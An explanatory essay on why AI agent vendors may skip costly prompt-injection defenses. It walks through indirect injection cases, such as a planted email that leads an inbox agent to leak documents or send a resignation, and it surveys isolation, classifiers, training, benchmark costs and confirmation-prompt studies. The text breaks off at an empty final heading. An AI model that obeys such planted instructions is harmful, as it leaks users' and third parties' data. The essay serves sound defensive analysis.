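# Market incentives to skip costly prompt-injection defenses in AI agent products

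## What is prompt injection, and which defenses make an agent less useful?

An AI agent is a product in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending email, opening web pages or running code. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker with access to the product can type that text in directly. In indirect prompt injection, which is more troubling for agents, the attacker plants the text in an email, web page or file that the agent later reads while working for somebody else. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration of the indirect form in 2023.

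Vendors, the firms that build and sell agents, can choose from several defenses, but some of the strongest make the product slower, more expensive or less helpful. A vendor that adopts one of these immediately faces higher computing bills or annoyed customers, while other people may suffer part of the harm if the vendor leaves it out. This may give vendors a reason to spend too little on protection, but it doesn't prove that they do, since skipping a defense is sensible when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Judging whether vendors spend too little requires knowing how the attack works and how much each defense limits the agent.

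### How the attack enters

A language model takes in a stretch of text and produces a continuation, one small piece (a token) at a time. On its own it cannot send anything to anyone. The vendor wraps it in ordinary software that runs a loop:

1. The user makes a request. The software places it in the context, meaning all the text that the model will process, next to the vendor's standing instructions and a list of tools.
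2. The model produces a tool call, for example a search for unread mail.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
4. The model processes the whole context again, new result included, and produces either another tool call or a final answer. After another call, the software goes back to step 3.

Suppose an assistant can read a user's inbox, browse the web and send email. The user asks it to summarize the morning's unread messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to find confidential documents in the mailbox and send them to an outside address. The instruction may be in white text on a white background, as in an example that Anthropic published in November 2025. The message enters the context at step 3. At step 4, the model chooses its next action from text that now contains both the user's instructions and the stranger's. If it follows the stranger's,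 it searches for the documents in its next call and sends them in the one after that. The user still gets a summary and may not notice anything wrong.

Prompt injection can do more than leak data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an internal test on the agent in its Atlas browser. The user asked for an out-of-office reply. While drafting it, the agent read a planted email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

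The weakness is in step 4. The user deserves more trust than a stranger's email, but the software joins both into a single sequence of tokens and the same layers of the model process it all, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains. Vendors put markers around outside content to show where it starts and stops. But the markers are also text, and according to *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker can write content that weakens or bypasses them.

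Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers learned to pass commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data, and the attack is now rare on websites. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a language model only predicts the next token and makes no distinction between data and instructions. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with real powers whom an outsider can talk into misusing them.

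An attacker also needs the agent to have certain capabilities. The software developer Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (anything the agent reads that neither the user nor the vendor wrote or checked), and a way to communicate with the outside. The inbox assistant has all three properties and would do its job poorly without them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, illustrates the combination with a similar email agent.

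### Defenses that the user notices

Isolation means designing the agent so that untrusted content cannot determine which actions it takes or where data goes. The simplest version fixes the plan before the agent reads that content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Before opening the calendar, the model writes a plan with two steps, which are to read today's entries and then email them to the boss's address. The software runs only those steps. A planted calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the address, though it can change what the boss reads.

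Willison proposed a stricter version with two models. A planning model can call tools but never processes untrusted content. A second model, which has no tools, reads that content, and whatever it extracts is stored in a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool but cannot read its value, which ordinary software fills in when the tool runs. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, builds on this approach. The model turns the user's request into a small program, and the software that runs it tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers that its policy forbids.

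*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyzes what two-model designs guarantee. An injection cannot add tool calls, but it can make the reading model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. That alone can cause a leak, because the reading model may copy private notes into a reply the plan was already going to send. Tracking the data prevents such leaks in some plans. In others, the next step depends on the reading model's answer, so an injection can make that answer reflect a private value and the attacker can infer the value from the step that follows.

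Suppose the user types, "Do what the email from my accountant asks." A strictly isolated assistant cannot do this, because it has to make its plan before it opens the email, and the task is written only in the email. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a simpler example, adding a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. The paper describes the "deepest open problem" for these defenses as the lack of a principled account of which such tasks can be secured.

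Researchers disagree about how much a fixed plan limits an agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data, so they expect a fixed plan to make agents only slightly less useful in most cases. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, think general-purpose agents need to revise their plans all the time. A user who asks the assistant to pay a supplier's bill may expect it to take the payee from the invoice, but a rule that payees must come from the user's own words would block the payment. Even without an attacker, a web service may move to a new address after the model writes its plan, and an agent that can't revise the plan will keep calling the old one.

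Xiang and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument for the inbox assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include among its tasks answering an email with whatever information the sender wants. The steps are fixed (read, search, reply), but the sender decides what the search is for, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that a planted instruction could widen it to sensitive material. AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark for these attacks, will not settle the disagreement, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy along the way, by the count that Xiang and colleagues cite. An isolated agent can therefore score well on it and still serve an accountant's client poorly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested CaMeL in systems of several cooperating agents and found that the pre-set plans caused failures on harmless tasks.

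A vendor can still allow the accountant's request by having the assistant ask the user first. A confirmation prompt shows the proposed action, such as an email with its recipient and text, and waits for approval. CaMeL also resorts to this when an action has to depend on untrusted content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the burden low for one email on a desktop screen. It grows when the user is listening to the assistant through a smartwatch, or asks it to tell every regular collaborator about next week's vacation and then leaves for the airport, because the messages wait until the user approves them. Even a careful reader can miss an attack, since an attacker can have the assistant encode stolen data in characters that do not show on the screen. People who face many such prompts may also stop reading them.

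Tool restriction removes or narrows the actions an agent can take, regardless of the model's output. If the vendor removes the assistant's ability to send email, the planted email cannot make it mail the documents out. But the assistant cannot send the vacation notice either, and the user has to send each draft by hand. An attacker can still steal data through browsing, by having the assistant open a web address that contains the data. The Frontier Model Forum lists link checks, which guard against this, among the defenses that developers have built. To be sure of preventing this, a vendor has to restrict browsing as well.

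Milder restrictions sacrifice less usefulness. The assistant might write only to approved recipients, or read only mail from trusted senders. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. After opening a stranger's email, the inbox assistant could then do only what the owner would let a stranger do. Most inboxes contain mail from strangers, so this rule would restrict the assistant much of the time. Meta's "rule of two" lets an agent have at most two of the three trifecta properties in a session without human approval. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security researcher Ariel Fogel considers this a helpful heuristic but not a complete defense, since some attacks need only two of the properties.

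Customers may not appreciate these defenses. In the blog post *AI Injection Attacks*, a member of Microsoft's Defender team gives the example of a user who wants a restaurant table booked, flowers ordered and a reminder emailed to his wife. An agent without access to his data and passwords can do little of that. According to the post, such an agent may look much less compelling to someone unaware of the risk.

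### Defenses that the user hardly notices

Vendors can also try to train the model itself to resist prompt injection. During training, Anthropic plants instructions in simulated web pages and rewards its models for refusing to follow them. OpenAI trained a separate model to invent attacks, had it test them against a simulated agent, and then trained the real agent on the attacks that worked. This method seems to be working, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

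A classifier adds a second check by using a separate model to flag or block suspicious content or actions. *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic's help page for its browser agent, describes one classifier that screens incoming content and another that examines each action before it runs. The user notices a classifier only when it raises an alarm, which may be false. Otherwise, the accountant's request and the vacation notice both go through. This makes classifiers very attractive to product managers.

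These safeguards have greatly reduced the measured risk. In its November 2025 tests, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. This rate is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted, and Anthropic wrote that even 1% was a "meaningful risk". The help page now gives a rate below 0.08% for a configuration with Claude Opus 4.8, though the two tests may differ, so the drop is not an exact measure of progress. Even the lower rate could make attacks worthwhile, because sending email is almost free. If that rate held outside tests, a planted message that assistants read in 10,000 inboxes could succeed in up to eight of them.

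It also might not hold, because a success rate describes only the attacks in the test, and attackers can change theirs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defenses with near-perfect results against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones. Training also leaves trusted instructions and untrusted content in the same context, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that some risk of confusion remains as long as they share it.

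Prompt injections are also hard to detect because a good one can look like an ordinary message. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likens the most effective real attacks to the tricks that con artists play on office staff. OpenAI argues that detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested this with pairs of businesslike emails that differed in a single clause, where the sender either falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or merely made a request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, told the emails apart about as well as chance. The test was hard because the classifiers saw only the email and not what the user had authorized, but a classifier that screens incoming mail on its own has the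 same limitation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also built an automated attacker that invents plausible circumstances instead of giving orders. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases against an email assistant that had resisted 99% of fixed attacks.

They draw an informal impossibility argument from this. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should act on the claim only if it is true, but the email reads the same either way. If the assistant cannot check, any fixed rule it follows will accept some false claims or refuse some true ones. The argument does not rule out a solution for agents that can check, for instance by looking up the approval in a system that the sender cannot write to. It explains why better reading alone will not stop every attack, and why OpenAI, which expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully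 "solved", also tries to limit the damage from attacks that succeed. When its software detects that ChatGPT is about to send something from a conversation to an outside site, it blocks the transfer or shows the user the data and asks whether to send it.

### Who can do what

Several parties can help prevent the planted email from leaking documents, but their powers differ considerably. The model provider trains the model and so determines how well it resists. The vendor, which may be the same firm, decides nearly everything else: whether to isolate untrusted content, which tools to include, when to ask for confirmation, which classifiers to run, and which settings users get by default. A vendor that rents its model from another firm cannot retrain it at will, but it can build isolation around it.

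The deployer, the organization that provides the agent to its staff or customers, can limit which accounts and files the agent can reach, keep logs, and watch for odd behavior. With Claude in Chrome, an administrator can restrict the agent to a list of approved sites or switch it off. Users have less control. OpenAI advises them to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need, read confirmation prompts carefully, and give narrow instructions rather than broad permission to handle the inbox. These measures do not let a user or deployer add isolation that the vendor left out of the product.

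An agent can also harm third parties, meaning people who neither sold, bought nor used it. (The Frontier Model Forum instead uses the term for merchants and websites that agents visit, which can sometimes detect what an agent has authority to do.) A user's mailbox may contain a colleague's salary, a client's contract or a friend's medical news. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that an agent handling a colleague's email may leak somebody else's data. Anthropic strongly advises against using its browser agent on sites that contain other people's personal information, but only the user can follow that advice. The other people can't change the agent's settings, and they may not know that an agent reads their mail.

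## How much usefulness, time and money do the defenses cost?

A defense can stop an agent from completing some tasks it used to complete and slow down the rest. It can also raise computing costs, and someone has to build and maintain it. Different people feel these effects first. Users notice a refused task or a long wait immediately, while the vendor notices only when users complain or leave. Whoever buys the tokens pays for the extra computing. A vendor that charges a flat subscription pays for every extra model call itself, while one that charges by usage can pass the cost on to the deployer. The vendor also has to pay for engineering before the defense stops any attacks.

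Defenses vary widely in how much engineering work they require. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 published defenses. About half plug into an existing agent from outside, but seven require large changes to its structure. Ten need people to help, for instance by writing security policies or approving data transfers, so customers end up doing some of the work.

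Delay and computing cost usually rise together. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured defenses for language models in general and found that those generating more output tokens took longer, used more energy and cost more through a paid API. A vendor that adds a second model to check the first one's work therefore pays more and makes the user wait longer.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

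Like Xiang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues thought the usual tests make defenses look better than they are, because few of the tasks depend on what the agent reads. They built a benchmark called AgentPI in which the agent's next step always depends on what it reads. The agent might have to choose a tool, copy an account number into a form, take one branch of an if-then instruction, or calculate something from the figures it finds. In the hardest cases, the user tells it to open a file and follow the instructions there, like the request to do whatever the accountant's email asks. Each type of task has an attack designed for it.

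Four of the eight defenses tested on this benchmark only change the text in the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. With these defenses, the agent took 94% to 105% as long as it did undefended and was about as useful, but they gave almost no protection.

The defenses that supervise the agent's actions slow it down much more. Task Shield, which has another model check whether each tool call serves the user's request, took 311% of the baseline time and used 274% of the baseline output tokens. Melon took 192% of the baseline time. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) explains that Melon compares the agent's decision with the one it would have made without the user's request, which requires extra decisions.

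Progent, which blocks tool calls that break a policy, needed only 79% of the baseline time, but Wang and colleagues attribute much of the saving to the agent refusing tasks early. With Progent, the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks fell below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Token use still rose slightly, perhaps because writing the policy used more tokens than the refusals saved.

Even the expensive defenses stopped only some of the attacks. Progent and Melon nearly eliminated attacks that made the agent call the wrong tool or abuse authority the user had delegated. They did little against attacks that supplied a wrong account number, made the agent take the wrong branch or corrupted a calculation. In those cases the agent makes a permitted call for a bad reason, so checking only the call will not detect the attack.

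Wang and colleagues count 34 of the 41 published defenses as unable to support tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads, although a few of the 34 can if a person steps in. Progent is among the seven that should support such tasks. The count is based on the defenses' designs, not on tests, and may be too generous.

The AgentPI tests are seriously limited because they all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A weak model writes poor policies and misunderstands feedback from a checker, so the same defense might reduce a stronger model's task completion far less. The extra time seems more likely to carry over to stronger models, since a second model call takes time whichever model makes it.

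More recently, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (*CapLite*, 2026) tested four published defenses and one of their own on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which are small enough to suit agents that run locally. Like Progent, the other three published defenses have the agent's own model write something that ordinary software then enforces. In IPIGuard this is a graph of planned tool calls, in DRIFT a planned sequence with a checklist of parameters, and in CaMeL a program. The table gives averages across the models, but totals for the attacks.

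| Defense | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Among the published defenses, each step up in protection came with fewer completed tasks. Progent's policies were both too strict and too lenient. Depending on the model, they blocked 25% to 77% of the agent's attempts to change something during attacks, yet still let 676 attacks through. Progent also used more than twice as many tokens as the undefended agent here, compared with a 4% increase in input tokens in AgentPI, so its computing overhead depends on the setup.

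These results are still weak evidence about the best agent products, which run on much larger models. The published defenses were also at a disadvantage, because their designers intended them mainly for large hosted models.

### What isolation costs: the case of CaMeL

CaMeL, the 2025 design with separate planning and reading models, is the best-studied attempt at isolation. Given a request to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack, the planning model writes a program with three steps:

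1. Query the applicant database and store the result in a variable.
2. Pass the variable to the reading model and store the summary it produces.
3. Send the summary to Julie on Slack.

Before each tool call, the software can check a policy, such as whether Julie may see applicant data. If an applicant plants an instruction to email the list to an outside address, the reading model may write a bad summary, but the program has no step that sends email.

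*Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. Other researchers have found much larger losses, and differences between the tests explain much of the disagreement.

Studies of CaMeL differ partly in whether they turn on its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Some injections succeeded with the checks off, but turning them on halved the share of tasks CaMeL completed, to 37.5%. Several studies leave the checks out, so they measure only the losses from fixing the plan in advance.

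The cost also depends on the planning model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, many small models could not write a program that ran. With one of them, Granite-4.2-8B, 68% of runs ended without a working program. The software prompts the model to repair a failed program up to ten times, and each attempt uses more tokens, which helps explain why CaMeL used 3.3 times the tokens of the undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a smaller overhead with GPT-4o, a much larger model, which used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens on the median task.

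The kind of work the agent does may matter most. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. This is about the least convenient setting for isolation, because the planning model has to plan clicks without seeing the screen. The plan therefore needs a branch for every foreseeable situation, such as a cookie banner covering the page or a browser that is already open. Plans averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo.

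On the tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the isolated version succeeded 28% of the time with one attempt. With five attempts, it solved 57% of them at least once, but that figure is an upper bound because it assumes somebody can recognize the successful attempt. Users of a real product would probably see a success rate closer to 28%, at 1.88 times the tokens. These tests did not include policy checks, which have little information to evaluate when an action is only a click at certain coordinates.

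Foerster and colleagues also show that even this result took considerable engineering. With a generic prompt, CaMeL solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. It solved 35 after they taught the planning model to observe and verify before acting, and gave it standard routines for common obstacles. They compare the effort to building earlier computer-use agents from scratch, so a vendor considering isolation may in effect have to build its product a second time.

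Changing when the agent plans can raise or lower its token use. Fides, a related design, has the planning model produce one action at a time instead of a whole program. In the same study, it solved about as many tasks as CaMeL but used 29.6 times the tokens of the undefended agent, because the planning model processes the full history at every step.

Later work has also repaired a gap in CaMeL's protection. Products increasingly divide a job among several agents, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that isolating each agent separately is not enough. In its test, one agent fetched the applicant data, and a coordinating agent put the summary into an instruction for a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole instruction as trusted, including the attacker's line, and added an email to the outside address.

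The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. The attack success rate was 12.9% with no isolation, 0.2% with each agent isolated separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. Foerster and colleagues likewise found that the quality of the planning model largely determines task success. These findings are the best reason to expect isolation to reduce task completion less as models improve, even if its design stays the same.

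### Damage that success rates miss

The measures so far are whether an attack worked and whether the agent finished its task. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Amazon point out in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) that an agent can pass both tests and still damage the user's data.

*The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a note by the same researchers, gives the example of translating product reviews into Spanish. One review contains a sentence telling the reader to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. A hijacked model outputs only that verdict, while a good translator translates the sentence like any other. But a model can also silently drop the sentence and still get a perfect score on an ordinary security test. The user is unlikely to notice the omission because the rest of the translation reads well. A model can likewise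 drop a request from an honest email or commands from a manual.

Hermon and colleagues measure this with inserted text designed so that the output shows whether the model obeyed it, treated it as part of the document, or ignored it. In one test, the model must list the universities in a document, and the inserted text asks which state Stanford University is in. If "California" appears in the answer, the model obeyed the inserted text. If Stanford appears in the list, the model treated the text as part of the document. If neither appears, the model ignored it. They define security as the share of cases in which the model does not obey the inserted text, and fidelity as the share in which it does not ignore it.

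In a test of 48 configurations of models and defenses on 1,168 examples, none scored high on both fidelity and security. Llama 3.3 70B without a defense scored 96.5% on fidelity but only 47.8% on security. After a form of security training called SecAlign, its security rose to 99.3% but its fidelity fell to 71.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.7% on fidelity and 85.2% on security, while GPT-5.4 scored 83.2% on fidelity and 74.0% on security.

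Two defenses with similar security can reduce a model's usefulness by very different amounts. Hermon and colleagues retested a smaller Llama model on the examples that had hijacked it, with each defense applied. With SecAlign, the model handled 54% of them correctly and ignored 37%. With DefensiveTokens, it handled 27% correctly and ignored 60%. A buyer who compared only attack success rates would see almost no difference between the two.

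Hermon and colleagues also tested 252 tasks with tools, and here their claim of a general tradeoff looks weaker. GPT-5.4 had perfect security and 67.1% fidelity, beating undefended Llama 3.3 70B on both, so a better model can apparently improve both. Still, GPT-5.4 omitted a third of the relevant content, and SecAlign lowered the fidelity of Llama 3.3 70B from 44.0% to 31.7%. The inserted texts were also fixed in advance, so the security figures don't measure protection against attackers who adapt.

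How much damage is worth accepting depends on the job. Suppose the system finds a suspicious passage and must either keep it or drop it. Let α be the probability that the passage is an attack that will work, C_sec the cost of a hijack, and C_fid the cost of losing a legitimate passage. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of α × C_sec, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α) × C_fid. Dropping is therefore better when

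α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

If hijacking an agent that makes payments does 99 times as much harm as losing a legitimate sentence, the agent should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. A translation service might have the opposite ratio and should then keep almost everything. A vendor that ships one default to everybody will therefore get it wrong for some customers. If a vendor counts only its own share of the harm, it will set the threshold for dropping text too high and filter too little.

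Further training can repair some of the damage. Hermon and colleagues did this with a SecAlign model, rewarding it most for processing suspicious text as data, less for ignoring it and least for obeying it. On document editing, a task it had not been trained on, the share of cases in which it ignored the inserted text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it obeyed the text in fewer than 1%.

### What the Defense Trilemma proves

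*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that one class of filters cannot remove every attack and leave everything else alone. The result is narrower than the title suggests.

They consider a "wrapper", which rewrites each prompt before the model processes it. Let D(x) be the rewritten version of prompt x, and let f(x) be a score for how badly the model behaves when given x. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The theorem concerns three properties:

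- The wrapper is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, meaning that D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, meaning that f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt, safe or not.

No wrapper can have all three properties if the space of prompts is connected (roughly, in one piece), the score is continuous, and both safe and unsafe prompts exist.

To see why, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and τ is 0.5. The wrapper has to leave every number below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.49 and 0.499. These numbers get arbitrarily close to 0.5, so a continuous wrapper has to leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete. The general proof is similar. The prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged form a closed set, meaning one that includes its own edge. Since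 the set of safe prompts does not include its edge, the wrapper has to let some borderline prompts through.

This example also shows how weak a failure the basic theorem guarantees. A wrapper that lowers every number above 0.5 to exactly 0.5 is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and fails only by leaving some prompts exactly at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this result is harmless if the model's behavior at the threshold is harmless. Under their stronger theorem, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but only if the score rises from the boundary faster than the wrapper can lower it. One model they examined, GPT-5-Mini, never scored above 0.5, so with the threshold at 0.5 it had no unsafe prompts and none of the theorems applied.

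Real prompts are strings of tokens, not points in a continuous space. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a complete wrapper that preserves safe prompts must rewrite at least two different prompts to the same text. This sacrifices little usefulness. A filter that replaces every malicious web page with the same blank page rewrites different prompts to the same text, and no user would object. The practical difficulty is telling which pages are malicious, which the theorem does not address.

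The result also does not cover classifiers that block text outright, checks on the model's output, human review, safety training or changes to the system's design. These include isolation and most of the defenses vendors use. The theorem does rule out a smooth text filter that catches every attack and never alters a safe prompt, so a vendor's claim to sell one would be false. It does not establish how many attacks a smooth filter would miss, or how much usefulness a vendor would have to give up to catch more of them.

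### Are the costs falling?

Some useful defenses already require little extra text or time. *INFUSE* (2026) added explicit warnings against injected instructions to the prompts of five models. These few lines of text cut the average success rate of a set of effective attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%, while separate guardrail software helped little. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combined signed messages between agents, content screening, narrower permissions and monitoring. Together these lowered the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2% and added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds, a delay hardly any user would notice.

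A check that needs more computation can also be practical if it runs only when needed. CausalArmor, which Kim and colleagues developed largely at Google, runs only when the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending an email. A small model estimates how likely that action is with the full context, with only the user's request removed, and with each piece of untrusted content removed in turn. If removing a stranger's message makes the action much less likely and removing the user's request hardly matters, the message is probably causing the action. In that case, CausalArmor cleans the message, deletes the reasoning that followed it and has the agent decide again.

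Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor with Gemini 3 Pro as a retail agent, against an attacker that tailored its text to the conversation. The attack success rate fell from 89% to 4%. The agent completed 71.0% of harmless tasks instead of 73.6% and took 1.38 times as long. PiGuard, a classifier, was faster and stopped nearly as many attacks, but the agent completed only 55.1% of harmless tasks with it. CausalArmor's delay looks like progress compared with AgentPI's 311%, though the models and tasks differ.

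Isolation defenses are starting to use less computing, but the number of tasks they cause agents to fail has not yet fallen. In Xu and colleagues' CapLite, software rather than the model derives the security rules from the tool descriptions. CapLite commits the agent to a list of actions before the agent reads anything, and allows an action only if its recipient, amount or destination appears in the user's request. No attack succeeded, and CapLite used 39% fewer tokens than the undefended agent.

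That saving is misleading, for much the same reason as Progent's. CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% for the undefended agent, a loss of about two-fifths. It used roughly 59,000 tokens per completed task, only slightly more than the 56,000 with no defense and far fewer than CaMeL's 344,000. Most of the gap in completed tasks comes from small models making poor plans. The tests also counted it as a failure when the agent asked the user to supply a missing recipient. A product that allowed such requests might recover some tasks, but they explain only 8% to 12% of the failures.

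Attackers can undo some of this progress by adapting, and cheap checks seem especially exposed. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, some of the attacks that got past the combined defenses encoded their instructions in unfamiliar formats. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker could spread an instruction over several messages so that none stands out, or tune the text against the small model if they know which one it is. CapLite's guarantee does not depend on recognizing an attack, so rewording the attack does not help. The guarantee still has gaps, since an attacker can influence what a message says, though not who receives it.

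Vendors can also train the main model to resist injected instructions, which adds no time or tokens to each task. Models don't become resistant just by becoming more capable. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the larger models in two families followed injected instructions more often than the smaller ones. But deliberate training has worked well for the leading vendors, which changes whether each of the other defenses is worth adding.

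Isolation is worth less when the model already resists most attacks. Suppose one task in 10,000 exposes the agent to a planted instruction, and a successful attack does $1,000 of harm, counting everybody's losses. (These figures are invented.) If the model follows one such instruction in ten, attacks cost an average of one cent per task, so isolation that stops all of them is worth a cent per task. If training lowers the rate to one in a thousand, the same isolation is worth a hundredth of a cent, but it still multiplies the token bill and blocks the accountant's request. If those costs come to half a cent per task, isolation is worth adding to the weaker model but not to the stronger one, unless a successful attack does more than $50,000 of harm. A vendor that leaves it out of the stronger product may therefore be making the right decision for everybody.

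This argument is weakest in its one-in-a-thousand figure, which is an average over test attacks. A real attacker will look for the best attack and reuse it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people hijacked every model tested. The attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time. These rates don't measure security in real products, because contestants concentrated on some models more than others, but they do show that one good attack can work on many models. If somebody finds a wording that works on the resistant model half the time and everyone starts using it, isolation becomes worth five cents per task in the example above until the vendor finds a fix.

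The other figures can change too. More people will plant instructions as agents become more common. A vendor that trusts its model may also let it handle payments or medical records, where one successful attack does far more than $1,000 of harm.

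## Do confirmation prompts protect users?

A confirmation prompt is probably the cheapest defense a vendor can add, because it needs no second model and no redesign of the agent. Instead, it requires a little of the user's attention each time the agent asks for approval. Each approval also leaves a record, which the vendor may later cite as consent if the action does harm. A vendor therefore has some reason to rely on prompts even if they stop few attacks.

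Most of the evidence about how well confirmation prompts work comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. One command can delete a folder or upload it to a stranger's server, and these agents have usually asked the user before running one.

### How often users say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic contrasts the figure with the 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans that users reject. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the contrast mainly shows that they read plans.

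The settings users choose are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. People who write such a rule have made some effort to avoid prompts.

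*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 cases, users had approved every action in advance because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

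### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also measured how often people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

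People caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier that approves or blocks actions for the user in auto mode, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Human review added little to the classifier. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

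Real users would probably do better than 13.6%. The testers worked in an artificial environment where their own code was not at stake, so they had less reason to read the prompts than real users do. Anthropic also gains from the result, since it supports replacing prompts with a feature that lets customers get more work out of the agent. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands each side refused, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

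Still, real users would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the classifier. Low stakes are also a less likely explanation for the decline within sessions, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Boredom may set in faster in a paid test than in real work, but the real users who switch their prompts off seem to be tired of them too.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

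### What the classifier misses

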